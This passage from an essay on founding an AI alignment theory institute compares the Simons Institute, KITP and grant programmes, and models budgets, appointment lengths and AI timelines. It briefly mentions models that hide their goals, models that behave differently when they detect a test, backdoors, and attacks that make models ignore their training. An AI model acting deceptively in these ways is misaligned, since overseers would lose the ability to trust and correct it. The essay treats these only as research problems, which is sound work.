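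For N = 15 and x = 1,003, the number 3 is a short digest of x. Anyone who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 can subtract one from each prime, multiply the results to get 8, and replace the exponent 1,003 with its remainder after division by 8, which is 3. When divided by 15, 2¹⁰⁰³ and 2³ both leave 8, and 7¹⁰⁰³ and 7³ both leave 13. But nobody knows how to find the digest without the two primes, and nobody can feasibly find the primes when N has several hundred digits. If real training works like this, institutes will have to keep full training histories, and a summary released by a company will not be enough.

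Aaronson also hopes that theorems about proof could help with AI debate. Some of these theorems show how a weak but honest checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy prover to reveal the truth. But they require a precise mathematical statement to check, and he suggests that stating "this AI will be nice" precisely may be 90% of the problem. Agent foundations researchers are also stuck on finding a precise statement.

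He would like his group to become a "theory consulting shop" to which alignment researchers bring problems. The group sits inside an ordinary department and has a three-year grant, doctoral students and two-year postdoctoral posts. It is much smaller than an institute, and it was able to start at once because the university already existed.

Theoretical computer science has its own institute, the Simons Institute at Berkeley, which began with a complaint about isolation. According to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing* (2013), leading computer scientists met in December 2009 to discuss their field's needs and ranked a large institute first. Universities competed to host it, and Berkeley won. The Daily Californian's *A game changer* (2023) reports that a $60 million grant paid for the first decade. That is $6 million a year, close to what KITP spends. The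 institute runs two programmes each semester and several over the summer, with about 80 people in each.

The Simons Institute's permanent staff is small. Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* mentions one senior scientist who was also a Berkeley professor, and counts more than a thousand visiting scientists in the first five years. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing Opens in Berkeley* (2014) reports more than 100 long-term visitors there at once in 2014.

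Outsiders propose the subjects of the institute's programmes. Kannan (2026), its associate director, invited proposals for programmes lasting a summer, a semester or a year, and for the first time for short intensive ones during term. This flexibility would suit a field that changes quickly. The institute's attitude to equipment would also suit the field. Kannan explained in 2013 that it had no plans for a supercomputer because theorists look for new methods that answer questions orders of magnitude faster. ARC has much the same aim of finding methods that are faster than random sampling.

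Alignment theorists already use the Simons Institute. In April 2025 it held a week on "safety-guaranteed" language models with IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, which paid for 32 professors and students to attend. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) describes talks on adapting cryptographic proofs to rule out hidden backdoors, and others on debate between AI systems, interpretability and attacks that get models to ignore their training. But the institute serves a whole discipline. For autumn 2026 it advertised fellowships in two programmes, spectral theory and pseudorandomness (Simons Institute, 2025), so an alignment theorist would have had to find a place in one of those or wait.

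The Simons Institute therefore adds little to KITP as a template, but it does show a founder where to look for people. Mathematicians who prove lower bounds or break encryption schemes are used to assuming a clever adversary, which a model that hides its goals would be. Physicists and biologists seldom have to make that assumption.

### Research with a use in mind

A founder could also choose people by the job they need to do together instead of by discipline. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a 1997 book by Donald Stokes, describes "use-inspired basic research", in which scientists seek deep understanding for a practical end. Louis Pasteur, for example, studied microbes both to understand life and to prevent disease.

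*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay by Greenspan and co-authors, proposes a use for alignment theory. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. In the United States, nuclear engineers must show that a new reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They trace how one fault could lead to another and combine the probabilities. For example, if a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, both fail together about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent.

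Nobody can yet make such an argument for a very capable AI system, because the basic science is missing. Greenspan and her co-authors want theorists to treat the future safety case as a source of research problems. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model behaves the same whether or not it detects a test. An interpretability researcher would have to find out how the model detects tests, a statistician would have to estimate how often its behaviour changes, and an agent foundations researcher might have to define what "the same" means.

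The idea of a "trading zone" comes from Galison's *Image and Logic*. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers had to build transmitters together, although each group had its own methods and aims. The physicists contributed electromagnetic theory. The engineers worked by asking what output a device gives for each input, and the physicists took this habit back to their own subject after the war, where it influenced quantum electrodynamics. The two groups needed only enough shared language to discuss the transmitters, and neither had to adopt the other's outlook.

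This is attractive in a field without a shared paradigm, but it may not help every line of theory equally. The essay recommends translators for work like agent foundations, which aims at safety but which applied scientists can't easily follow. It also recommends scouts to look for theories like computational mechanics, whose relevance nobody in AI safety saw until outsiders pointed it out. An institute could hire one or two people for each job quite cheaply.

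Greenspan and her co-authors acknowledge that scholars normally use the idea of a trading zone to analyse collaborations rather than to create them. Their wartime example had a government, a deadline and a device that either worked or didn't. A safety case for advanced AI has no such clear test yet. If companies or regulators wrote the case, they might choose claims that existing methods can support, and theorists would then spend their time on those. The proposal helps a founder decide who should share an office, but not how long to employ them or what to buy.

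### Three ways to spend $20 million a year

A rough budget shows how much the choice of model would matter. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a resident theorist costs $300,000 a year, an engineer $500,000, a month's visit $15,000 and an external professor $30,000. Each model also has $3 million of overhead. A visitor would cost about $500 a day, more than twice KITP's figure, because many alignment theorists have no employer to pay them while they are away.

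| | Physics model | Complexity model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident theorists | 35 ($10.5m) | 12 ($3.6m) | 15 ($4.5m) |
| Engineers | 0 | 0 | 12 ($6.0m) |
| External professors | 0 | 100 ($3.0m) | 0 |
| Visitor-months | 300 ($4.5m) | 400 ($6.0m) | 0 |
| Compute | $2.0m | $4.4m | $6.5m |
| Overhead | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Total | $20.0m | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| Researchers and engineers present on an average day | 60 | about 45 | 27 |

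The total is ambitious but realistic. Resolution, a nonprofit started by people from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding from the philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant would pay for any of the three illustrated institutes for eight years. Resolution's plans do not closely follow any of the three models, since it is starting with an existing team, one funder and heavy spending on automated research.

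If companies refused all access to their models, the biology version would lose the most, because it spends $12.5 million of its $20 million on engineers and computers, mainly to examine large models. The engineers could still work on open-weight models, but nobody could check whether their findings held for the closed ones. The physics version would lose very little, because its theorists would train most of the networks they study. The complexity version would lose little beyond what its researchers could learn from company visitors.

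The biology version would also waste the most money if good theories needed only small networks. If $500,000 a year of computing were enough, it would have $6 million a year of unneeded computing, which could have paid for 20 more theorists. The complexity version would waste $3.9 million a year and the physics version $1.5 million. Some of the 12 engineers would also have too little to do.

The physics version would be short of computing and engineers if theorists turned out to need large models and could get them. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, its $2 million computing budget would keep about 114 chips running all year, or about three per resident, with no engineers to maintain them. Matching the biology version's engineers and computing would take another $10.5 million, which it could find only by giving up all its visitors and 20 of its 35 residents.

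The three versions of the institute also differ in how quickly they could change course. If residents and engineers have long appointments, the physics and biology versions can each redirect only $6.5 million within a year. The complexity version can redirect $13.4 million, because it can invite different visitors, let external posts lapse and rent fewer computers. The tradeoff is that only 12 people are there every day, and a hard problem such as ARC's may need a larger group that works on it for years.

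The complexity version also assumes that 100 suitable people already have jobs elsewhere. Researchers at 466 institutions applied to the Alignment Project's first round, which is some evidence for this. But applying for a grant doesn't show that someone can produce good alignment theory, and many of the applicants may have wanted money for research they were already doing.

On these numbers the biology version is the riskiest, but it may still suit somebody who wants to study the inside of capable models, because the other two versions have nobody to build the instruments. The budget mainly shows that the choice depends on two beliefs about evidence: how much access companies will give to their models, and how large a network a theory needs. The founder could hold either belief without an opinion on whether alignment theory resembles biology.

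### How long to promise a post

The case for an eight-year appointment depends heavily on when AI systems can do research themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100.

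These dates refer to different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and companies could automate much of AI research well before that. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. OpenAI's date is the company's own target. A founder can reasonably expect a date between these extremes, but she can't plan around a single year.

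New institutes also take time to open. *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute* (Yang, 2012) announced Berkeley's award two and a half years after the planning meeting of December 2009. *UC Berkeley chosen to host new computing center* (Physics Today, 2012) gave January 2013, 37 months after the meeting, as the date for the first programmes. On the same schedule, an institute whose planning started in December 2026 would hold its first programme in January 2030, 22 months after OpenAI's target and less than three years before the Metaculus date. Its first eight-year appointments would end in 2038. If the median superforecaster is right, a second round of appointments would also end before artificial general intelligence arrived.

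Moving existing groups is much faster. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the announcement of its grant to July. Resolution's staff already knew each other and had a research programme. But such an institute inherits its founders' views about which problems matter. In a divided field, those views are a large part of what a careful search might have corrected.

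Long promises would also tie up a lot of money. Eight years of salaries for the illustrated residents and engineers happen to come to $84 million in both the physics and biology versions. The complexity version's come to about $29 million. If automated researchers arrived early, they would probably take over running experiments and maintaining software before they took over deciding which definitions were right. The biology version's engineers would then lose much of their present work, although its computers would become more valuable because automated researchers would run on them. The physics version would have the people to direct automated researchers but could afford to run few of them.

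Resolution is betting on this combination. Its founders think theory makes automation more useful by helping people decide which automated research to trust, and they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". If they are right, automation makes theorists more valuable for a while. Outsiders will find the bet hard to assess until Resolution has some results.

The institute could still offer eight-year appointments, provided it guarantees the salary and leaves the subject open. A theorist who knows she will be paid until 2038 can drop a programme that an AI system has overtaken, whereas someone on a two-year contract has to finish what she promised. Eight years of funding for a fixed research plan would be hard to defend. The founder could also commit to reviewing how the institute divides its money between theorists, engineers and computers whenever automated researchers pass a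 test she has named in advance, such as reproducing the institute's best result of the previous year without help.

### Founding nothing

A funder could instead give the money to researchers where they already are, as the UK-led Alignment Project did. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 from a £27 million fund, an average of £450,000 each. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing credits and help from UK AISI's researchers.

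The fund moved quickly. UK AISI opened applications on 30 July 2025, closed them on 10 September and gave shortlisted teams four weeks to work on full proposals with a sponsor. The Canadian partner announced its share of the projects in February 2026, less than seven months after the launch. The whole fund, roughly $35 million, would cover the illustrated institute for less than two years.

It also avoided choosing a single model of institute. The projects include work by economists at Yale and MIT on how rules and incentives could control AI systems. In another project, Surya Ganguli, one of the theorists who solved the linear network, is working with Eva Silverstein on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Neither group had to join an institute designed for the other. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*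 that if today's dominant methods stop working as AI improves, the world will need outside researchers whose ideas are "uncorrelated" with them. Sixty separate teams suit that purpose because they are less likely to share a mistake than 35 residents of one institute.

But grants are usually short. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. One of them, led by Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto, uses simulated particle physics data because researchers know exactly what produced it. This could help with the theory of data that learning mechanics lacks. A year is long enough to build the data set but probably too short to find out what it implies for language models. Another project, on estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, overlaps with ARC's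 work, but the two groups would have to arrange their own meetings.

A grant programme can also end as quickly as it began. UK AISI first said it would open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. The project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, though other academic grants will follow. By then, people from the team that ran the fund had left to found Resolution. They had seen more proposals than almost anyone, so their decision to build an organisation is a hint that grants alone don't meet the field's needs. They may have had other reasons, though, including the chance to do research themselves.

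Greenspan suggests something between the two in *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*. She would start with small trading zones, where a few basic scientists, applied scientists and policy people work on one narrow question, such as a single assumption in a safety case. Neighbouring groups would then coordinate, develop a common language and share resources, until together they were large enough to ask governments for something on the scale of CERN.

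She is wary of large projects that governments or companies direct from the top, because they may settle on a narrow goal before anyone understands the problem. Big projects can also draw money away from other research. In the 1990s, physicists who studied solids and liquids told the US Congress that a giant particle collider would do this to their work, and Congress cancelled the collider. A large alignment institute could take grant money from researchers it doesn't employ. Resolution has set aside a small part of its base grant for researchers elsewhere, which is one way to limit this loss.

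Greenspan offers no example of small AI safety collaborations that grew in this way, and growth from the bottom is slow. Ten groups of four people also won't maintain shared instruments for eight years unless somebody employs the engineers, and a grant to a professor doesn't create a post for a theorist who has just lost hers. If the main shortage is money for people who already have jobs, grants are better than an institute. The case for an institute is that it can provide lasting posts and shared equipment, which grants don't.

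A funder could test this cheaply before choosing, by paying for ten small collaborations for two years and recording what each asks for when its money runs out. If most want more time with each other, the funder should pay for visits. If they ask for the same kind of engineer, that would be a reason to set up a shared centre. If they ask only for another grant, the funder doesn't need to pay for a building.

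### Signs that an institute has copied the wrong model

A founder who has already copied a model needs to notice early if it doesn't fit. These signs should be visible within two or three years, before the first long appointments end:

- Theorists wait weeks for computing time or for an engineer, while offices for visitors stand empty. The institute has probably copied physics for work that needs instruments.
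- The same thirty people come to every programme, and most of them ask for a salary instead of an invitation. The institute relies too heavily on visitors.
- External professors list the institute on their web pages but spend less than a fortnight a year there.
- Working groups keep producing comparisons with markets, brains or ant colonies, and nobody can name a measurement that would count against one of them.
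- Engineers spend most of their time adapting tools to the latest model, and no theorist has used the tools to test a prediction. An institute built like the Broad needs users as well as platforms.
- Much of the computing budget goes unspent, or people spend it on larger runs only because the money is there.
- The institute's best results come from staff who have an exemption from its usual rules.
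- Asked why a rule exists, the director can only answer that Perimeter, Santa Fe or the Arc Institute has it.
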